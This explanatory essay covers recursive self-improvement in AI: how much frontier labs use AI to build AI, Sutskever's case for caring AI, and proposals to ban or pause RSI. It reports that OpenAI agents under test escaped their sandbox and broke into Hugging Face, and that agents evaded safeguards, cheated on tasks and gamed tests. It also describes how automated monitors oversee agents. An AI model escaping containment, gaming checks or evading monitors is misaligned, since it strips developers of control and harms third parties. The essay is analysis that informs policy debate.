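# Whether to Avoid Building Self-Improving AI, and How Developers Could Be Stopped from Using AI to Improve AI

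## What self-improving AI is, and how AI is already used to build AI

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to make a more capable AI system, which then helps to make the next one, and so on. The idea dates from the 1960s and was theoretical for most of its history. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published figures on how much of their own research their models now carry out. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models.

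People disagree about whether developers should build self-improving AI. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, complained that AI companies had fixated on the idea of a self-improving AI. He thought it would be better to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning beings whose experiences can feel good or bad. During 2026, some people called for banning or pausing self-improvement, while others argued for continuing. All of them need to know what self-improvement is and how much of it already happens.

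### Good's argument and three terms

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A short history of the idea in the magazine Foom gives an early reason for expecting this of machines in particular. Source code is a much simpler material than living tissue, so a program should be able to change itself more easily than an animal can.

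Self-modification, self-improvement and RSI are different things, and the argument needs all three. Self-modification means only that a system changes its own code, its trained parameters or the software around it, and the change may well make it worse. Self-improvement is a change for the better, so something has to determine what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, defines it as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, as measured by some evaluator, which might be a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model. RSI also requires the improved system to do some of the work of the next improvement. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has improved an output, but this isn't RSI, because the chatbot is no better at writing or correcting its next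 draft. Good's explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast from one round to the next, and researchers disagree about whether they would.

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more narrowly. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says it has not reached. This can be called fully autonomous RSI, in which AI systems propose, carry out and approve the improvements with little or no human direction. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from "open-ended" RSI, in which it also rewrites the standard. A more modest category is AI-assisted AI development, in which people use AI systems to do part of the work of building other AI systems, whether or not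 the resulting systems help make further improvements.

### A loop that runs through a company

The word "self" suggests a single program that edits its own code, and researchers have built such programs. Usually the program is an agent (a model that works in a loop, using tools, until a task is done) that rewrites its own prompts, tools and memory while the underlying model stays the same. But most of what frontier developers do is less direct. A model helps staff write code, the code is used to train a new model, and the new model takes over the old one's job. This improves the whole company, including its people, agents and data centres. A rule against programs that rewrite themselves would not cover this process, because nothing in it edits itself.

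*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, the research makes it possible to run AI systems that are faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable, and these systems may speed up research further. The report attributes progress to three main inputs. The computing power (compute) that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. AI can contribute to any of the three. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that AI training repeats constantly, and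 has improved circuits for production chips.

### Making a frontier model, step by step

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a deliberately simple account of how a developer makes a model. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, so that the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then applies techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to draw out particular abilities. Making a model also involves much other work, and AI's share of the work varies a lot from step to step.

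Research starts with deciding what to try, and people still do most of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, sorted the output of the company's coding agents by phase of research, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August. Anthropic tested the smaller decisions researchers make each day. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed its models only what came before, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These rates overstate the models' ability because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other moments, when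 the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, and a researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is.

AI has taken over coding more than any other part of building AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines that reach production, while Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code comes from automatic generators. But lines of code are a poor measure of work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of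 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers still direct and review Claude's coding, and review has become a bottleneck.

Developers then run experiments to find out which changes to include in a full training run. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, in which it must speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

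A more open-ended trial concerned a problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed all of their own experiments and closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Both of Anthropic's exercises also gave the model a score to improve, which many research questions lack.

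Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already supplies better data for training later models, through "thinking" models that reason at length before they answer. But according to Chen and colleagues, training a model on its own output works when the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades when they can't.

AI agents now help monitor and repair training runs. At OpenAI, the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably between January and August 2026, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally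 take two or three days.

Developers then evaluate the models they have trained, and other models now do much of the grading. Chen and colleagues rank graders by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement works about as well as its grader. Several of the developers' own statistics depend on graders in the lower part of that ranking. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model.

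OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But a model can start work on its successor before the public sees it, because developers can use a model inside the company before releasing it or without releasing it at all. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic's staff had this kind of access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the company's charts mark that period separately.

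### From assistance to a closed loop

Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of self-improvement by who or what approves the changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as in ordinary AI-assisted coding. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result decides whether a change is an improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop. This is partly a retreat from relying on models to correct themselves. Earlier experiments showed that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse, so newer systems use an external check. However, the survey covers published research, and Chen and colleagues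 acknowledge that they can see industrial practice only as far as companies disclose it.

For work inside a company there is a finer scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic used it to build an R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The company introduced the index in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

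- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds the problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. The company based the ratings on its own records, including Slack messages.

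A person can supervise AI agents while giving very little attention to each action. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month. A second monitoring system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. AI systems therefore already do most of the checking of individual actions, while people still choose the goals and decide whether to deploy.

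### How far to trust the developers' figures

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher "a few days". Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that in mid-August agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. They also don't measure output, since an agent can run for hours without producing a useful result.

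The interns also need a fair amount of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows for human direction, but it makes the milestone weaker than its name suggests.

Lines of code, shares of work and agent-hours measure different things, so the published numbers can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is further along. The companies also report these numbers themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

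One outside check has appeared since, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

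That fits the company's own statement that none of its measured work is fully autonomous, and it comes from people who had no part in producing the index. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

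## Sutskever's case for AI that cares about sentient life instead of AI that improves itself

Sutskever complained about self-improving AI in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, on 25 November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI had published most of these figures. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The company aims to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Patel asked how SSI planned to make such a powerful technology go well. Sutskever's remark about self-improvement takes up only a few sentences towards the end of a long answer, so any orderly version of his argument is a reconstruction.

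### The argument

1. AI companies have all fixed on one big idea about what to build, the self-improving AI.
2. They did so because there are fewer ideas than companies.
3. The powerful AI systems of the future will themselves be sentient.
4. People feel some empathy even for animals, because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself. That is the most efficient way to do it, so a sentient AI might come to care about others in the same way.
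5. It may therefore be easier to build an AI that cares about sentient life than one that cares about human life alone.
6. An AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life" would be better to build than a self-improving AI, and in time everyone will want it.

"Aligned" here means the AI's aims and conduct match what its makers intend. Sutskever concludes that companies should aspire to build AI that cares about sentient life.

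Sutskever's case depends almost entirely on the claim that an AI that cares about sentient life would be *better*, and the rest of the list gives that claim little support. The reasoning about empathy compares this AI with one that cares only about people. It compares neither with a self-improving AI, so even if it is right, it gives no reason to prefer a caring AI to a self-improving one.

Earlier in the interview, Sutskever had explained why ideas were scarce. He said AI researchers tried many things from about 2012 to 2020, then from 2020 to 2025 mostly scaled up pretraining, because adding data and compute reliably gave a better model and companies like a low-risk way to invest. He thinks testing new ideas takes less compute than people assume. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer,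 the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment.

This is a decent explanation of why companies share a training method, but it doesn't explain why they share the goal of self-improvement. A simpler explanation for the goal is that a model that writes code is useful to the company that makes it. Even if companies did adopt the goal because they lacked a better one, it could still be a good goal.

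Sutskever made the claim about sentience tentatively ("there's a case to be made"). When Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He later said that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people or be democratic, or some combination of these. He seems much more committed to the general idea that the first such systems must care about others than to the exact wording.

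Sutskever had long shown less interest in how people would control such a system. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* is a transcript, with commentary, of an interview he gave while co-leading OpenAI's "superalignment" effort. According to the commentary, his only thought in the interview on how people would steer a superintelligence was a comparison with keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down.

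Nobody yet knows how to make an AI care robustly about sentient life. Sutskever suspects that alignment is hard because today's models generalise badly, meaning that what they learn in training carries over poorly to new situations. This would make both their grasp of human values and their pursuit of them fragile. People generalise far better, which he takes as proof that a machine could too. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (December 2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people have a very strong general ability to learn, but thinks that they are less robust than Sutskever believes and that language models learn better than their critics realise. If he is right about people, their example is weaker evidence that an AI could be made to care robustly.

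Sutskever didn't raise a further difficulty. If better generalisation made an AI's values more reliable, it would presumably also make the AI a much better learner, and so a better AI researcher. The discovery that let SSI solve the alignment problem would then also supply the main ingredient for self-improvement.

### Proposals to make the aim safer

Sutskever warned that even a sensible aim like this one could turn out badly for people if an extremely powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. He said developers should perhaps not build a reinforcement-learning agent "in the usual sense", meaning one that pursues a reward without letting up. He called human beings "semi-RL agents", who pursue one reward until their emotions make them tire of it and then pursue another. His other examples were the market, which he called short-sighted, evolution, which he called clever in some ways and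 dumb in others, and a government designed as a permanent fight between three branches. He didn't say how to build an AI that works like any of these.

Sutskever also wanted a short list of aims that companies could use when they are about to build such a system, with care for sentient life as one candidate. He thought it would be "really materially helpful" if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence. He said a computing cluster the size of a continent could be extremely powerful, and he hoped for "some kind of agreement" to restrain such systems. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this, and he didn't propose a unit for measuring the cap.

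A year later, OpenAI took up a similar idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's own abilities grow.

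A cap of either kind limits how capable an AI may become but doesn't restrict the method, so a developer could still use AI to improve AI as fast as it liked below the cap. The cap might reduce the incentive to do so, since a developer has less to gain from a fast process that has to stop at a known point.

Sutskever had predicted that AI companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and that their alignment strategies would converge. Altman's statement is consistent with the first prediction. But his stated reason, that people must remain in control of the future, is closer to Patel's objection than to care for all sentient life.

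Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. If the "first N" of them care for sentient life, he can see things going well, "at least for quite some time". This is the closest he came to explaining how his aim would protect anyone, but he didn't say how large N is or what happens when somebody builds the next system without the same care. The earlier systems might be strong enough to keep it in check, depending on how fast it could overtake them. If AI can rapidly improve AI, the caring systems might have to improve themselves to keep their lead. They would therefore protect people best if self-improvement is slow or somebody has restricted it, and Sutskever's proposal doesn't ensure either.

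For the long run, Sutskever considered a world in which every person has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report now and then. The person would approve the reports but would no longer take part in anything, which he called precarious. His solution, which he said he didn't like, is for people to become part AI through a far more advanced version of the company Neuralink's brain implants, so that they understand whatever the AI understands.

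Mowshowitz later raised the same long-run question more generally in *AI #197* (December 2026). He opposes handing the future over to AI, but he sees very strong forces pushing that way and thinks the known alternatives look even worse once somebody has built a superintelligence. He argues that if people can't find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. Sutskever has a plan for that situation, but it is a weak answer to Mowshowitz because Sutskever dislikes it himself.

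### A system that learns on the job

Earlier in the interview, Sutskever compared the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. It would do much of its learning by trial and error after its release, and would not be able to do every job from the start. He thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has misled people on this point, because humans don't meet that standard either. People start with a foundation of skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and pick up what they need as they go, which researchers call continual learning.

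In the simplest version of today's reinforcement learning, as Sutskever explained it, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem and learns nothing until it has proposed a solution and received a grade. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, has a running sense of how well the driving is going, and can manage after about ten hours. Such an estimate, made before the final result is in, is called a value function. Sutskever thinks that people's value functions are remarkably robust, and that some principle of machine learning would let an AI learn as people do. He has opinions about what the principle is but said that circumstances kept him from discussing them.

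Patel saw two ways in which such a learner could become far more powerful:

- It could become as good at AI research as Sutskever himself, or better, and then make its own learning algorithm more and more capable.
- Many copies could work in different jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds. The resulting model could do every job in the economy, and would in effect be superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software".

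Patel then asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, though its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds. Sutskever didn't discuss the learner that does AI research, but the question Patel ended on was only about deployment.

This learner would be a self-improving AI in the ordinary sense, since it is supposed to get better by changing itself as it works. Whether the improvement is *recursive* depends on the job. A copy that works in a hospital may become better at diagnosis, but knowing more medicine won't do much to help it build the next AI. A copy that works in an AI laboratory might find a better learning algorithm. If the developer then gives that algorithm to every copy, the next round of research begins with better researchers,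 which meets the earlier definition of RSI. Pooling what the copies learn makes it harder to separate recursive improvement from the ordinary kind, because the hospital copy would also acquire the researcher's skills.

So the AI Sutskever would build instead of self-improving AI is also designed to improve itself, and a developer could make that self-improvement recursive by assigning the AI to AI research.

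Sutskever did have one doubt about how well RSI would work. Patel mentioned a common picture of it, in which a million copies of Sutskever on a server come up with new ideas. Sutskever said he didn't know how much the copies would add but expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. A few minutes later, he suggested a partial remedy. If several agents work on the same problem and can see what the others are trying, each has a reason to try something else.

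### Choosing an aim and preventing a use

An AI could both improve itself and care about sentient life, since the first describes how it becomes more capable and the second describes what it wants. Sutskever gives no reason why a developer couldn't set a caring AI to work on its own successor, and the AI might be glad to do it, since a more capable successor could cure more diseases. It might also refuse because the work seemed too dangerous, but that would depend on its judgement of the particular request, and the developer could then retrain it or use a different model.

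In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, Landymore reports. Unlike Sutskever's proposal, this restricts how a model is used, and it applies regardless of what the model cares about, though two weeks is a short wait.

Perhaps it's unfair to expect this much from a few sentences in an interview. Sutskever asked what companies should "aspire to build" and didn't claim to be proposing a ban. A change of aspiration could matter, because a company whose main goal isn't automated AI research may put less money and fewer people into it. But the effect would probably be modest, since engineers will use a model that saves them days of work whatever the company's mission is.

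The proposal makes more sense as a claim that developers should first build an AI that reliably cares about sentient life, and only then let it help build others. This would fit Sutskever's emphasis on the first N systems, although he didn't put it this way. "Robustly" would also have to mean that the care survives every later round of changes, including changes that people no longer understand well enough to check.

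One of Sutskever's suggestions would leave AI systems unable to do AI research. He said that a superintelligent AI could be both useful and narrow, and that there could be many of them, each very good at something such as litigation. A system that understands only litigation couldn't be used to improve AI. But Sutskever expects competition to push companies into every profitable niche, and AI research would surely be one of them. Patel also pointed out that a system that learns as people do could learn any job. Sutskever answered that rivals wouldn't want to repeat the huge investment behind each speciality. Patel replied that the first company with such a system could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said that his strong intuition was against it.

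He may also have left out the use of today's models to improve AI because he doesn't expect them to get far enough. He thinks that what AI companies are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out", and that an AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, current models that help build more of the same kind will run into the same limits. There was little sign of such limits in 2026, given how fast Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew. But Sutskever had said that models would keep improving for a while, so that growth doesn't refute him.

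*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Sutskever more broadly for talking through most of the interview as if the systems he is discussing were certain to arrive, even though he admits that nobody knows how to build them. This matters for self-improvement too, because without a design, neither Sutskever nor his critics can say whether an AI that cares about sentient life would be harder to use for AI research than the models that already do some of it.

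### Safe Superintelligence since the interview

SSI planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while making sure that safety always remained ahead, according to its website as quoted by Fortune (2025). This plan allows SSI to use AI in its own research as long as safety stays ahead. In the interview, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. He added, with some hedging, that this might change the company's plans.

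On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment and a long-term partnership. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform should give SSI about ten times as much capacity to train its systems, and that the two companies will work together on improving Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to the deal only after a rare look at SSI's secret research. Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* includes another statement, in which he described the work as focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. This is consistent with what he had told Patel about human learning. He did not mention self-improvement or care for sentient life in either statement.

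In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that the company was about to launch its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that the model updates its weights (the trained parameters that determine its answers) while it reads a document. Existing models hold a new document in temporary memory and lose it when the conversation ends. If the speculation is right, SSI has built an early version of the system that learns on the job, and it literally modifies itself. The evidence is thin. It includes a social media post by a researcher who claimed to have tried a model from a company he didn't name, and Sutskever said nothing.

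No launch appears to have followed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that examined SSI that month, found "No model, no product, no paper". Even after considering Baker's remark, it estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything publicly in 2026, and a 42% chance that SSI would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

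## The case for prohibiting or suspending self-improvement by law

Sutskever hoped that AI companies would choose a better goal. In September 2026, several scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress asked governments to step in instead. Some wanted to prohibit self-improvement, and others to suspend it until people know how to do it safely. Their proposals differ a good deal in what they would forbid, but their reasons are much the same.

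### The argument

Most supporters give only part of the argument, but their statements fit together like this:

1. AI that improves AI would become more capable faster than people could test it.
2. A fault in one system could pass to the systems it helps to build.
3. People could lose control of the resulting systems and never regain it.
4. A limit is easiest to set before AI systems can run the whole process without people.
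5. So governments should prohibit or suspend self-improvement now.

People already struggle to check what AI companies build, as the bottleneck in Anthropic's code review shows. Nat Purser works for a research institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," she said in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Governments are slower still. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly, three AI governance groups said that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap.

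Amodei made a similar point about his own industry in September, writing that RSI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Campaigners quote the line against him in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

But AI could speed up testing too, so the premise holds only if testing speeds up less than development. That seems likely for tests that have to run for a long time, such as monitoring how people misuse a model over several months, and for anything that requires legislation.

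Developers use current models to help build new ones, which raises the worry that the new models will inherit faults. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks it is absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. A model that has learned to game its tests might write some of the next model's training data, or grade its answers, and so teach it the same habit. People could remove the fault only if their tests were good enough to reveal it.

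BOL News reports that Bengio has discussed cases in which agents allegedly tried to evade safeguards, cheat on tasks and coordinate in ways nobody had told them to. These cases suggest that current models have worrying faults. They don't show that a fault survives into the next generation of models, and neither AI Safety Connect nor the Future of Life Institute gives an example of one that did.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that if AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors autonomously, "we will lose our ability to monitor, understand or control them". He attributes this view to "most experts" but cites no survey. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate covers AI in general and doesn't isolate the risk from self-improvement.

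Bengio considers a wider range of outcomes. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he calls the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and says the shutdown of a banking system would still be very serious. But a banking system can recover, so only the worst outcomes support the claim that people could never regain control. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of early regulation, concedes that current models are unreliable and that experts dispute the predictions about RSI.

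Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, argues for acting early. He said in a television interview that the technology he wants to ban doesn't exist yet, but "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. A technology is easier to ban before companies rely on it. There may also be little time left. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

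Acting early also has a weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening, so a law against it would at first stop nothing that either company admits to doing. If people keep handing the work over to AI gradually, there may never be an obvious last moment to act.

Some critics of the campaign accept part of its argument. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, argues that fear of self-improvement has become "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified". But it also opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and supports laws to prevent this worldwide. So a narrow ban might attract quite wide agreement. Most of the dispute is about how much else to forbid.

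### The Hugging Face breach as an argument

Campaigners often cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited this breach, along with incidents at Anthropic and Meta, as the reason his bill was needed. Lawmakers introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after the breach was disclosed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

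None of these accounts describes the agents as improving themselves. The breach matters to the argument because OpenAI lost control of its models during a test, when it should have been watching them closely, and didn't know at the time. If that can happen while people run the process, a process with fewer people in it looks more dangerous. But the breach is just as good an argument for stronger isolation, shutdown powers or legal liability, and a developer could be subject to all of these and still use AI to improve AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026), Khanna himself concluded both that companies should face liability or criminal penalties when their AI does illegal things and that self-improving AI should be banned.

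### Would a ban delay medical and scientific benefits?

A law that slows AI down would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Some people would die before researchers found a drug that might have saved them. An essay in Hyperdimensional warns of policies that "ban AI progress in crucial domains like biomedicine", and compares the campaign to the part of the climate movement that came to oppose energy use in general rather than carbon emissions. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei cites AI's benefits as one reason why stopping or pausing its development would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

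Supporters of a ban don't deny AI's benefits. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders acknowledges AI's value in scientific research and health care but considers the technology too dangerous to leave to the companies. Other supporters say they want a delay, not a permanent end, so that the benefits would come later and more safely. An opinion piece in Common Dreams asks how any benefit could be worth "the one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns".

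The comparison should count only the risk that a delay would remove, because a ban on self-improvement would not eliminate the whole one-in-six risk. Suppose that a one-year delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, this would save 80 million lives on average, which is more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. The delay would then be worth it even if the AI could have prevented every death in the world for a year. But this conclusion depends on the assumed reduction. If the delay made no difference to the risk, or let a less careful developer build the AI first, people would forgo its benefits for a year without being any safer. The campaigners' statements include no estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk.

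The benefits people would lose also depend on what the law forbids. Under a ban on fully autonomous RSI, hospitals and drug companies could still use existing models, and people could still build better ones with AI's help. People would lose more under Sanders's bill, because nobody could fine-tune the largest models during its pause, even to make them better at reading medical scans.

### What each proposal would forbid

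Bengio's proposal is among the narrowest. He wants a ban on "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement" where it might take AI systems beyond meaningful human oversight, BOL News reports. People could still use AI to help build AI. Bengio also wants treaties and institutions to govern AI, a task he compares to controlling nuclear weapons. "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place," he said in The Straits Times.

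The civil society statement of 24 September calls on governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". Its signatories object that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to use those limits as a starting point for one common threshold, which someone independent of the companies would verify. An independent authority would have the power to enforce the rules, including for internal deployment, where companies use AI to build AI. The signatories also want auditors to be free to choose what they test and to publish what they find.

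The Future of Life Institute signed that statement and issued another four days later. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, says that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers know how to make it safe. He credits this demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Pressure is weaker than a ban, and Brakel doesn't say how much companies would have to limit their use of recursive self-improvement. By November the institute was demanding more. Aguirre said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too.

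Khanna announced his Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" or change "their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own". A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each developer would report to it. Employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

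The summary can be read in more than one way. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input, which might leave out a system that improved itself but kept its objectives. Khanna explains in IANS that he means AI that people no longer train because it can train itself. That is close to Bengio's wording and would exclude most of what developers do today.

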